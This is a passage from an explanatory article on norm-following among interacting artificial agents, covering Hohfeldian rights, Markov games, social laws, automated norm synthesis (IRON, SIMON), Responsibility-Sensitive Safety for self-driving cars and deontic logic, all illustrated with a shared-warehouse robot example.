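# Norm-following among interacting artificial agents, programmed and learned

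## Tasks, rights, duties and norms among artificial agents

Norms for artificial agents are shared rules about what robots and computer programs may, must and must not do when they act alongside one another. An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, say that the agents in such a system perceive their environment, act on their own for a certain period to achieve goals, and may improve by learning. Trading programs on a stock exchange and self-driving cars at a junction both fit this description.

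Computer scientists have studied norms in systems of artificial agents since at least the early 1990s, borrowing ideas from law, sociology and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) define a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly stated norms, and the system specifies how far agents can modify those norms. The definition deliberately lets agents disobey, because software specifications had often ruled out illegal behaviour without specifying what should happen if it occurred anyway.

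### Why machines with different owners need norms

If one company owned every robot in a building and controlled them all with one program, the program could plan all the routes together, and there would be little need for norms. Coordination is harder when the robots belong to different firms, each of which has given its robot its own objective and will not let a competitor control it. Boella and colleagues describe the problem as achieving efficiency at the level of the system while respecting each agent's autonomy. They list three solutions: central control, which severely damages that autonomy; control built into the agents, for instance by "social laws"; and structural coordination, which includes the learning of norms.

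In an example warehouse, delivery robots with different owners share one floor. Each robot moves one square per step and loses 1 point per step, so its objective is to deliver in as few steps as possible. The operator forbids all robots from entering the loading bay, where people work. A robot delivering a parcel to the far side needs 4 steps to go through the bay and 10 to go around it, so breaking the rule saves it 6 points.

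Elsewhere on the floor, one aisle is so narrow that only one robot fits. When a priority robot, one with an urgent order, waits at the entrance, the robot inside must leave the aisle within 20 steps, even if that interrupts its own task. A robot can also reserve a charging point through a booking system, and the others must then stay off it during the reserved slot. In the wide corridors, the robots keep to the right.

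### What a norm is, and what it is not

A norm is a shared rule that sorts the actions an agent could carry out into permitted and not permitted, and that others expect the agent to follow. Physical constraints are not norms, so a robot that cannot drive through a wall is not obeying a rule about walls. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) compares a train that people can board without a ticket, at the risk of an inspection, with a metro station whose gates keep them out. Even the gates only make violation difficult, since a determined passenger can break them. According to the book, the concept of a norm does not make much sense where violation is impossible in every conceivable way. Designers can build a system so that an agent cannot carry out the forbidden action, which is called regimentation, or they can leave violation possible and respond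 to it with sanctions (*Reasoning about Norms Revision*, 2018).

Keeping to the right is a convention, a regularity that each agent follows because the others do. A robot that drifts to the left meets oncoming traffic and loses time, so nobody needs to fine it. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, similarly distinguish conventions, which may persist through coordination alone, from norms, which are backed by social regulation or the threat of sanction. They acknowledge that the literature often blurs the two, and they use the words interchangeably for their own model. In the warehouse, once most robots keep right, self-interest is enough to make the others do the same. Self-interest won't stop a robot from cutting through the loading bay, because when every other robot goes around, the bay is emptier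 and the short cut is at least as good as before.

A norm is also different from the agent's own objective. The warehouse robots count only their steps, not whether they enter the bay. An owner could add a penalty of 50 points for entering the bay to its robot's objective. The robot would then avoid the bay in the same way it avoids long routes, weighing the penalty against the gain, and would drive straight in if the short cut was worth 60 points. The operator and the other owners would still expect it to follow the rule.

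Andrighetto and colleagues add three requirements. Norms should be contextual, so that a rule for driving applies only in traffic. They should be prescriptive, meaning that agents who know a rule also know that others can hold them to account for breaking it. They should also be followable, meaning that agents are physically able both to comply and not to comply. This last requirement is easy to miss when writing rules. If a second robot has broken down at the far end of the narrow aisle while the priority robot blocks the near end, the robot between them cannot get out, whether it has 20 steps or 200, so it cannot comply with the rule.

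### Duties, prohibitions, permissions and rights

A prohibition is something a norm forbids an agent to do, such as entering the bay. A duty, which logicians call an obligation, is something a norm requires an agent to do, often by a deadline. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) defines both precisely. Its prohibitions forbid the effects of certain actions at all times. Its obligations have a precondition that triggers the duty, a postcondition that is true once the agent has discharged it, and a duration τ within which the agent must do so, as in "pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps". In the aisle, the precondition is that a priority robot is waiting, the postcondition is that the aisle is empty, and τ is 20 steps.

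Prohibitions and duties are formally interchangeable, since a prohibition on entering is a duty to stay out, and the same work points out that negating the effects turns one into the other. In practice, a robot has to do different things to comply with them. To obey a prohibition on entering the loading bay, it only has to check the next square before it moves. To fulfil a duty to leave an aisle, it must notice the trigger, keep track of the time and plan a way out. Violations are also harder to prevent for duties. The operator can put a gate across the loading bay, but a gate can't make a robot leave an aisle. Andrighetto and colleagues argue more generally that the environment can block an action but can hardly force one from an agent that makes its own decisions, so designers usually fall back on incentives and deterrents.

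Permissions can be weak or strong. An agent has weak permission to do anything that no norm forbids. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) treats strong permissions as exceptions to prohibitions and duties. For example, a repair robot may enter the bay although robots in general may not. The paper also separates regulative norms (duties, prohibitions and permissions) from constitutive norms, which define the terms that regulative norms use. A constitutive norm could settle, for instance, whether a robot with one wheel over the painted line counts as being "in" the bay.

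A right is a claim that one agent holds against others, and it puts a matching duty on them. This analysis comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B does something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Suppose robot A has booked the charging point. Every other robot then owes A a duty to stay off, so A can release them from it, for example if its battery turns out to be full. No robot can release another from the ban on the loading bay, because that duty isn't owed to any particular robot.

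Hohfeld thought that "right" was a name for several different things, and he paired each with the position it creates for someone else.

| If robot A has | then robot B has | At the charging point |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | A has booked the slot, and B must stay off |
| a privilege | no claim | Nobody has booked, A may charge, and B cannot demand that A leave |
| a power | a liability | A can book, and by booking put a new duty on B |
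| an immunity | a disability | B cannot cancel A's booking or transfer it |

Wesley Hohfeld's 1913 essay opposed the assumption that all legal relations reduce to rights and duties, according to a page at Pomona College. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, a report by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, summarises Réka Markovich's view that any software system meant to implement law needs Hohfeld's distinctions between legal relations to avoid a terminological mess.

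Institutional power, the term here that people most often confuse with others, is the standing to change others' duties or rights by an act, such as granting a reservation. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a priest whose church does not permit him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid because he had the power to perform it, but he may face a reprimand because he lacked permission. A priest too ill to stand still has this power, though he is physically unable to use it.

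The charging point also shows the difference between permission, standing and practical ability. Suppose the operator allows each robot one booking per shift, but the booking system accepts a second. The second booking is valid, so the other robots must keep away, even though the robot that made it has broken a rule. A robot with a dead radio has the standing to book but cannot do so. Any robot can physically roll onto the charger without booking, but this puts no duty on anyone.

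Most of these norms apply to roles rather than to individual machines. A role is a position in a system that carries tasks, duties and rights for whichever agent holds it. A robot holds the role of "priority robot", for example, only until it delivers the urgent order. The philosophers Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela, whom Andrighetto and colleagues cite, describe a social norm in four parts: the kind of individual it addresses (F), the group to which that individual belongs (G), the task required (T) and the circumstances that call for it (C). In this warehouse (G), a delivery robot (F) ought to clear the aisle (T) when a priority robot is waiting (C).

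When an agent breaks a norm, others may respond with a sanction, such as a fine, exclusion from the floor, or a signal of disapproval. De Vos and colleagues also use "sanction" for positive reactions to behaviour the group approves of.

### Policies, rewards and Markov games

Such robots can learn their behaviour, so programmers don't have to write it out move by move. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In the warehouse, it might be a neural network that takes the robot's position, battery level and nearby robots as input and outputs a direction to move in. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The robot starts with a poor policy, makes deliveries, loses a point per step, and shifts towards the actions that lost it fewer points. If it trains on the step count alone and explores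 enough, it will find the 4-step route through the loading bay, because its training adds no penalty for using that route.

With several agents on the floor the usual model is a Markov game. It goes back to Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recounts. At each step the floor is in some state: where the robots are, how charged they are, who has booked what. All robots choose an action at once. The state then changes, perhaps with an element of chance, in a way that depends on everyone's actions together, and each robot receives its own reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the agents' objectives may compete. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) includes the more realistic case in which each agent sees only part of the state, and it writes what agent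 i learns to maximise as

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(a_t, s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t, $a_t$ is the list of all the agents' actions at that step, and $r_i$ is the reward that agent i gets as a result. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, an agent loses about 3.4 points on the route through the bay and about 6.5 on the route around it, so breaking the rule gains it about 3.1 points, compared with 6 without discounting.

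The reward depends on $a_t$, the actions of all the agents. A robot can do badly because another is blocking the aisle, and its best policy depends on the other robots' policies.

This model contains states, actions and rewards, but no norms. A designer can add a norm by deleting the forbidden action from the game or by attaching a fine to it, which changes the rewards. Norms can also be kept outside the game as an explicit list that the agents consult or try to work out, as in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Finally, a pattern such as keeping right can appear in the policies the agents end up with, even if nobody specified it.

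Deadlines are also awkward to handle in this model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* concentrates on Markov policies, under which an agent's action depends only on the current state and the step number. Such a policy is enough for the loading bay. In the aisle, however, a robot following one cannot tell whether the priority robot arrived just now or 19 steps ago, unless the designer adds a waiting-time counter to the state. The alternative is the more general form in *Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that uses the whole history of states and actions. This gives the agent far more information to learn from, but also makes it harder to find what is relevant.

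### Following a norm and complying by coincidence

A log without violations is weak evidence that a robot follows a rule, because the robot may comply for unrelated reasons. For example, a robot that is prohibited from entering a loading bay may stay out only because all its deliveries are on the near side. Another may have learned to go around the bay because pallets blocked the entrance during the month it was trained.

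An agent follows a norm when its behaviour depends on the norm. We can test this by giving the first robot a parcel for the far side, so that it would gain by breaking the norm, and seeing whether it gives up the 6 points. We can also change the norm by having the operator open the old bay, close a different one and announce the change. A robot that follows the norm then reroutes, but the robot with the pallet habit does not.

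This is a modest standard. Boella and colleagues report a stricter one from the sociologist Göran Therborn, who holds that normative action comes from wanting to do the right thing, not from serving a goal. It is hard to say what that would mean for a delivery robot, and their own definition makes no assumptions about an agent's inner workings. On the modest standard, a robot that goes around because the fine is larger than 6 points is following the norm, though it may well stop once it can tell that nobody is watching.

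The matter is urgent because agents are taking over roles from people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that such agents could strain and ultimately break the norms that humans maintain, and it calls for normative competence that goes beyond superficial compliance. Normative competence is the ability to work out a group's norms from its behaviour and sanctions, and to act on them. One shortcoming the paper lists in current methods is that agents trained in groups by reinforcement learning cannot recognise existing norms.

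*NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer agent in a simulated community and directly tests whether it can infer what the community permits and apply this in new situations, where a habit that fit the norms by chance is less helpful. Strong models largely followed stated norms but struggled to infer norms from social interaction.

### Two research traditions

That split in the results resembles an old division in the research. Shymanski and colleagues describe two strands. One treats norms as explicit, prescriptive rules, backed by sanctions, institutions or designated authorities and often expressed as obligations and permissions. It studies how agents reason about, adopt or construct these rules. The other treats norms as regularities that arise from the bottom up through repeated local interaction. Researchers in this strand say a norm has "emerged" once a large enough fraction of the agents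 follow it.

The warehouse has both explicit and emergent norms. The operator wrote the ban on the loading bay. The norm of keeping right could have started with a few chance encounters in a corridor that went better on one side than on the other. An explicit norm needs an author with authority and some foresight, but anyone can look it up and check behaviour against it. An emergent norm can arise without an author, but it may be a poor one because nobody chose it, and a newcomer has no text to read.

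The boundary between conventions and norms is not firm. Andrighetto and colleagues imagine an algorithm that observes the agents, proposes a norm when it detects a pattern, and lets the agents vote on it. An operator who notices that the robots keep right and starts to fine those that do not turns that convention into a norm backed by a sanction.

### Questions for comparing methods

Methods from both traditions claim to get agents to respect norms, and they start from very different assumptions. Five questions bring the differences out.

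- What must the designer know beforehand? To ban robots from the loading bay, the operator needs to know where the bay is and that robots do harm there. The aisle rule takes more: which orders count as urgent, whether 20 steps are enough, and what a robot should do if its only way out of the aisle leads through the bay.
- What must the agent observe? A robot can read a written rule, or its designer can build the rule in. An unwritten one has to show in what others do or in how they react. *NormGym* makes this fairly easy, with public and immediate sanctions. A private fine at the end of the month would give a learner much less to go on.
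- How much experience does the agent need, and how many violations does it commit on the way? A robot that learns to avoid the bay by entering it a hundred times has put people at risk a hundred times.
- Does the method cope with change? The operator may move the bay or cut the 20 steps to 10, and a new owner may bring in robots that learned to keep left.
- Does it handle duties and rights as well as prohibitions? A ban on a fixed place is the easy case, since it is permanent and the same for every robot. The right to the charging point comes into being when one robot books. It binds all the others, and it ends when the slot runs out or the holder gives it up. A method that keeps every robot out of the bay may still have no way to represent whose slot it is.

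## Rules fixed at design time

A designer who knows the warehouse well enough can set its norms before the robots start work. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) built a theory of such rules, which they call social laws. They wanted to avoid both central control, which requires a single programmer to rewrite the programs whenever a robot joins or leaves, and complete freedom, which may require robots to negotiate at every step or lead them to overload a central controller with requests.

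Under a social law, each programmer accepts some limits and relies on the other programmers to accept them too. If the designer requires agents to keep right, instead of waiting for that convention to arise, the agents lose some routes but avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

### When a social law is useful

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, every agent is in some state and chooses an action. A constraint (a, φ) forbids action a in every state where the condition φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. A legal plan assigns to every state an action that the law does not forbid there.

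The designer then marks as focal the states that agents may start from or want to reach, such as "at the depot". A law is useful if, for any two focal states $s_1$ and $s_2$, there is a legal plan such that every execution of it starting in $s_1$ passes through $s_2$. The result of a robot's move depends on what the other robots do, so the plan has to succeed whatever they do within the law.

When designers make a law stricter, each robot can predict the others more easily but has fewer actions to choose from.

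Suppose the narrow aisle is the only link between a depot at its west end and a packing station at its east end. Robots cross in both directions and cannot pass each other inside it. The two focal states are "at the depot" and "at the packing station".

The operator could start with a single rule, that no robot may move onto an occupied square. This prevents collisions, but a robot entering from the west can meet one entering from the east in the middle. Either could back out, but the rule doesn't require it, and if other robots have followed them in, neither can. This law is too weak because no plan guarantees that a robot will get across.

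The operator could instead allow only eastbound traffic. Robots would then never meet head-on, and all of them would reach the packing station, but none could return to the depot for the next parcel. This law is too strict here, but it would be useful in a warehouse with a second route for the return journey, so judging it requires knowing the warehouse's layout.

A working law needs more detail. A robot may enter only if the aisle is empty and no robot at either end has waited longer. If two arrive at opposite ends in the same step, the eastbound one goes first. Once inside, a robot may not stop or turn back, and waiting robots must stand clear of both exits. If 10 steps pass between one robot's entry and the next, a robot with three others ahead of it, counting the one inside, waits at most 30 steps, whatever the others are delivering.

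The same law fulfils the duty to clear the aisle within 20 steps of a priority robot's arrival, because any robot inside leaves within 10. The model contains only prohibitions, so the designer writes this duty as a ban on every alternative, including standing still. Letting priority robots jump the queue is riskier, because a steady stream of them could keep an ordinary robot waiting for ever, and the law would stop being useful. The operator can prevent this by letting at most one priority robot overtake each waiting robot.

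"Useful" here means only that a law lets agents reach their goals. A law that leaves the loading bay open to robots can be useful even if it endangers the people working there, because the model does not include them as agents. The designer has to add their safety as a separate requirement.

### Traffic laws for a grid of robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on an idealised floor of n × n squares, where m robots receive destinations at random times. Their first law, which suits robots without sensors, requires every robot to keep moving along one fixed, snake-like path that visits every square. The robots never collide, but one may have to cross almost every square to reach a nearby destination, which can take around 10,000 steps on a 100 × 100 grid.

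Robots that can detect others on adjacent squares can do better, but the obvious rule, that each robot gives way to the one on its right, fails. Four robots that reach a crossing together from four sides will all wait forever. The authors warn that simple give-way rules quickly lead to such deadlocks.

Their second law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the floor, with blocks of 2m × 2m squares. Directions alternate from one street to the next. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first, and if robots arrive together, those travelling along columns have priority. Each robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block containing its destination. Inside that block, it follows a prescribed pattern of waiting and moving.

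If a robot alone on the floor would need t steps, this law lets it arrive in t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible by comparison as the floor grows. For a destination about n steps away, that is roughly three times as long as the robot would take alone, or about 300 steps on the 100 × 100 grid. The guarantee assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, which means about ten robots on a grid of that size. Under the law, each owner still decides which deliveries to make and in what order.

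The two traffic laws and the aisle law all require the robots to have certain abilities. A robot at the west end of the aisle cannot see who is waiting at the east end, so the operator has to provide a signal light or a shared queue.

### How hard it is to find a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote their traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed law efficiently, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case.

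They prove this by rewriting a standard logic puzzle as a design problem. The puzzle is a list of statements such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means finding a way to make them all true. In the rewritten version, an agent must pass through one state per statement, and the action "x" moves it forward only if the law forbids the action "not x". Choosing what to forbid is then the same as solving the puzzle.

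The problem stays NP-complete when each state offers only a few possible moves. It becomes tractable if the number of focal states is also fixed, the plans are short, and each plan runs through a predictable sequence of states. If any of these three conditions fails, the problem is hard again.

Another way to make the search easier is more promising for real robots. A robot's state usually has several parts, such as position, battery level and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each part. A law about closing windows, for example, does not affect where a robot ends up when it turns left. With this structure, the search takes polynomial time, so the effort does not grow exponentially with the number of states. The designer has to repeat the search only if the warehouse changes.

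Often several laws will be useful. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing the one that imposes the fewest constraints, since it gives agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change. A minimal law would not make every robot pause for five steps before entering the aisle, even though the pause would not break the guarantee.

### Rules proposed from observed conflicts

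A designer who cannot foresee every conflict can let a program watch the running system and propose rules as conflicts occur. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presented such a program, called IRON. The rules still come from one central source, and the agents do not have to learn them.

When two cars collide in a simulation, IRON looks at what one of them perceived just before and creates a norm for that situation, such as "if a car on your left is heading right, stop". It sends the norm to all cars, which may obey or violate it, and then scores the norm in two ways. Effectiveness depends on how often obeying the norm avoids a collision. Necessity depends on how often violating it causes one:

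$$r_{nec} = \frac{w_C\, m_C}{w_C\, m_C + w_N\, m_N}$$

Here $m_C$ counts the violations that led to collisions, $m_N$ counts the harmless ones, and the weights $w_C$ and $w_N$ were 2 and 1 in the experiments. If cars broke a norm ten times and three of those violations led to collisions, the norm's score would be 6/13, or about 0.46. IRON blends each new score into a running average. It drops norms whose averages stay low and merges groups of norms that do well into more general ones.

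IRON can measure whether a rule is necessary only if some cars break it. If every car always stopped, IRON could not detect that stopping was pointless, and so could not prune the rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz's guarantees, by contrast, depend on agents obeying the rules.

The main experiment simulated a junction of two roads on a 19 × 19 grid. Three cars entered at every time step, and cars ignored the norms 30% of the time. There were 216 possible norms, and so more than 10⁶⁵ possible sets of norms. In all 100 runs, IRON settled on a set that prevented collisions as long as cars complied.

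In one typical run, the first collision came at tick 13 and IRON created its last norm at tick 3,215. Four norms remained after merging and did not change for another 10,000 ticks. Three scored at least 0.73 for necessity. The fourth, which requires a car to stop when the car in front is driving the same way, scored only 0.33 because most violations did no harm. IRON kept it because the threshold for dropping a norm was 0.2. A higher threshold might have removed a rule that prevents rare collisions.

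Cars needed 27.1 ticks on average to cross under these norms, against 46.1 with traffic lights and 19 with no stops. The traffic lights were a rather weak baseline because they let only one of the four lanes go at a time. More impressively, IRON still settled on a set of norms in every run when cars broke half the norms that applied to them, and it stopped finding stable sets only when violations exceeded 80%.

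IRON proposes a general rule such as "give way to emergency vehicles" only after it has separate evidence for ambulances, police cars and fire engines. Its successor SIMON, which the same team introduced in *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2014), can generalise from ambulances and police cars alone and backtrack if the wider rule performs badly. Across 200 simulations for each method, the best version of SIMON produced about 42% fewer norms than IRON and 61% fewer conditions for agents to check, with similar effectiveness, but took about 14% longer to settle.

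The same team gives a practical reason for this work in *Online Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*: designing norms by hand is slow and error-prone. But a program like IRON learns from collisions, so an operator would want to run it in simulation before using it with real robots.

IRON would also handle the aisle poorly because it looks back only one tick from a conflict; a longer look back is left to future work. When two robots meet in the middle of the aisle, the mistake was entering it several steps earlier. A rule drawn from the last step would make them stop one square sooner, but they would still be stuck.

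### Duties and rights of way for automated cars

Road traffic poses the same problem as the warehouse at higher speed, with human drivers and cars from different manufacturers sharing the road. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, proposed a set of programmed duties called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted to express the legal duty of care mathematically, and started from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way but never take it, be careful where you cannot see well, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

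The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as $a_{max,brake}$. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at $a_{max,accel}$ during that time. It then brakes at $a_{min,brake}$ or harder. With speeds $v_r$ for the rear car and $v_f$ for the front car, the distance it needs is

$$d_{min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max,accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{max,accel})^2}{2a_{min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max,brake}}\right\}$$

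The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance the front car travels. For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at no more than 8 m/s², the formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

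When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has a duty to restore it. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than the stated limit, and then it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it may not set off while the gap is still too small. The safety proof starts from the fact that the gap must become unsafe before any collision, and the duty begins at that moment. The formula leaves just enough room for a car that fulfils the duty to stop or recover a safe gap, and the same argument then applies again.

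When several cars are nearby, each car works out the limit for every neighbour and obeys the strictest. This works because the authors chose duties that do not conflict on roads where all lanes are parallel. If they had also required cars to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car in the middle could have had to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

Junctions also need rules for right of way. A car on the main road has right of way over a car on the side road, but the side-road car may still merge if the other has room to stop, since in dense traffic it might otherwise wait forever. If the side-road car fails to yield, the main-road car must still avoid it if it can do so safely.

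#### What the distance assumes about other drivers

The 40.4 m figure depends on how hard the front car can brake, which the rear car cannot know. The distances below are for different front-car braking rates, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Assumed hardest braking by the front car | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| No limit (stops instantly) | 65.4 m |

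If the designer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10, a rear car that does only the minimum required can hit it at about 6 m/s. Assuming the hardest possible braking avoids this, but then every car must treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, which slows traffic badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the values, since the values determine what drivers may expect of each other.

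The engineers' association IEEE published a technical standard covering the kinds of assumption involved, IEEE 2846, in April 2022, and IEEE (2022) lists it as active. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers of safety models must take into account. It does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE's working group notes that errors in perception fall outside its scope, so the standard does not address a car's failure to see a lorry.

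In April 2025, IEEE published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, that helps developers apply the assumptions and find suitable values for them (IEEE, 2025). An amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and kinds of road user. IEEE reported in May 2026 that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer (IEEE, 2026).

### Proofs, missing foresight and disobedience

Rules fixed in advance need no training, and designers can prove properties of them before anyone is at risk. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a company would have to drive some 30 billion miles to show by testing that an automated car was a thousand times safer, and start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about rules such as their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model avoids most of this driving,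 though it covers the car's decisions, not its sensors. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) takes the proofs for RSS further, with formal safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. It treats the two cases separately and assumes that a car stops completely before it changes from one to the other.

However, a proof's guarantee holds only while its premises are true. If a robot breaks down inside the aisle, all the others wait forever, because the law lets them enter only when the aisle is empty. The operator can write an exception for breakdowns, but only after thinking of them. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that designers sometimes don't know in advance what the agents will be like, and that the agents may change.

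Programs like IRON add rules when something goes wrong, so designers don't have to foresee each conflict. For now, though, designers must still foresee what should count as a conflict and which features of a situation a rule may need to mention. IRON's cars perceive only three neighbouring squares, so IRON cannot produce a rule about battery levels. *Norm Mining, Identification, and Detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of methods that detect, create or adapt norms, and found gaps in how well the methods scale, adapt and carry over to the real world.

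The other weakness is that agents may not obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all agents do, and ask at the end of their paper how much damage rogue agents could cause. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that obeying some laws may be irrational even for well-behaved agents when they have different designers. He proposes looking for stable laws, which agents have reason to obey. Morales, Wooldridge and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2017) later used an evolutionary method to synthesise norms, and tested it in simulated traffic.

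The aisle law is only partly stable. Robots have their own reason not to enter against oncoming traffic, because they would get stuck. But a robot can save up to 30 steps by jumping the queue when the aisle is empty, which delays the others. The ban on the loading bay is not stable at all, because the short cut through it is worth 6 points.

RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to evade another car that breaks the rules. Evasion is sometimes impossible, as when a car in the middle lane has others on every side and cannot stop all of them from hitting it. A warehouse operator has more options than a driver. It can block some forbidden moves, including those of robots that are still learning, and it can monitor for the remaining violations and penalize each one by more than 6 points.

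## Representing duties and rights, and agents that reason about them

A robot can obey a law that its programmer built into it without having a record of that law. If the operator moves the loading bay, every owner has to rewrite its robot's program. Designers can instead give the robots a list of norms as data that a program can read and reason about while the robot works. Each owner still decides how its robot uses the list.

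### A norm as a record

The precondition, postcondition and time limit of a duty, described earlier, make up part of such a record. A robot also needs to know whom the norm binds, to whom it owes the duty, and what it must do after a breach. The operator could write the two duties from the warehouse like this:

| Field | Aisle duty | Charger reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any robot in the aisle | Every robot except A |
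| Owed to | The waiting priority robot | Robot A |
| Condition | A priority robot is waiting at the entrance | A has booked the slot |
| What to do | Be out of the aisle | Stay off the charging point |
| By when | 20 steps after the priority robot arrives | Throughout the slot |
| What ends it | The robot has left, or the priority robot has gone elsewhere | The slot is over, or A has given it up |
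| After a breach | Warn the other robots that the aisle is blocked, and pay 10 points | Leave at once, and pay A 10 points |

The aisle column is a template. When priority robot P arrives at step 100 and robot R is in the aisle, the program fills in the names and the time, so that R owes P a duty to be out by step 120. If R is still inside after step 120, the program marks the duty as violated and adds the two duties from the last row.

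An event on the floor triggers the aisle duty, but A's own act creates the reservation. The list therefore needs another type of record for powers, stating who can perform an act and which duties the act creates or removes. When A books a slot, the program adds one duty for each other robot, and when A gives up the slot, the program deletes those duties. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes eFLINT, a programming language for norms that supports both duties and powers. Each duty or power in eFLINT links the agents on both sides, as in Hohfeld's pairs.

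These two types of record are enough to represent Hohfeld's four positions. A's claim to the charging point is the same record as B's duty to stay off it, read from A's side. A has a liberty to charge (a "privilege" in the earlier table) if no record obliges it to stay away. A's power is the record that lets it book. A has an immunity against B if no record gives B a power to cancel A's booking.

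So a program establishes liberties and immunities by searching the list and finding nothing, which is safe only if the list is complete. If a radio fault keeps A's booking from reaching B, B will treat the charger as free. Designers must choose what a robot should assume when it finds no norm. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) distinguishes permissive closure, under which anything not forbidden is permitted, from prohibitive closure, under which anything not permitted is forbidden. It recommends the permissive default for simple acts like walking and the prohibitive one for sensitive acts like sharing personal information. In the warehouse, the operator might apply the permissive default to the corridors and the prohibitive one wherever people work.

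### Duties that arise from a breach

A list of norms is more useful if a program can work out what follows from it. The simplest tool is standard deontic logic, which grew out of work by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in the 1950s. It writes Op for "it ought to be that p", and counts Op as true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every situation in which all agents do what they should. Two principles do most of the work:

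$$O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (Op \rightarrow Oq) \qquad\qquad \neg(Op \wedge O\neg p)$$

The left-hand principle carries a duty over to whatever that duty requires. The right-hand one rules out contradictory duties.

The logic fails on the last row of the table. Let c mean that the robot clears the aisle in time, and w that it sends the warning. A false alarm would send other robots on a detour, so a robot that clears the aisle in time should not send one. Suppose that R does not clear it:

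1. The robot ought to clear the aisle: $Oc$.
2. It ought to be that if the robot clears the aisle, it sends no warning: $O(c \rightarrow \neg w)$.
3. If the robot does not clear the aisle, it ought to send a warning: $\neg c \rightarrow Ow$.
4. The robot does not clear the aisle: $\neg c$.

Lines 1 and 2 imply a duty not to warn, while lines 3 and 4 imply a duty to warn. The right-hand principle rules out having both duties, so the four lines contradict each other, even though all of them are sensible and could easily be true together. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the four lines also imply a duty to ram the shelves.

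Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, and logicians call a duty like the one in line 3 a contrary-to-duty obligation. Rewriting line 3 as $O(\neg c \rightarrow w)$ removes the contradiction, but the line then adds nothing. Every robot clears the aisle in an ideal world, so "if it does not clear the aisle, it warns" is trivially true there, and so is "if it does not clear the aisle, it rams the shelves". The program would still conclude that R must not warn anyone. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) shows how to use a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to test whether a set of norms is consistent and whether each norm adds something to the others. Both are hard for people to see in a large rulebook.

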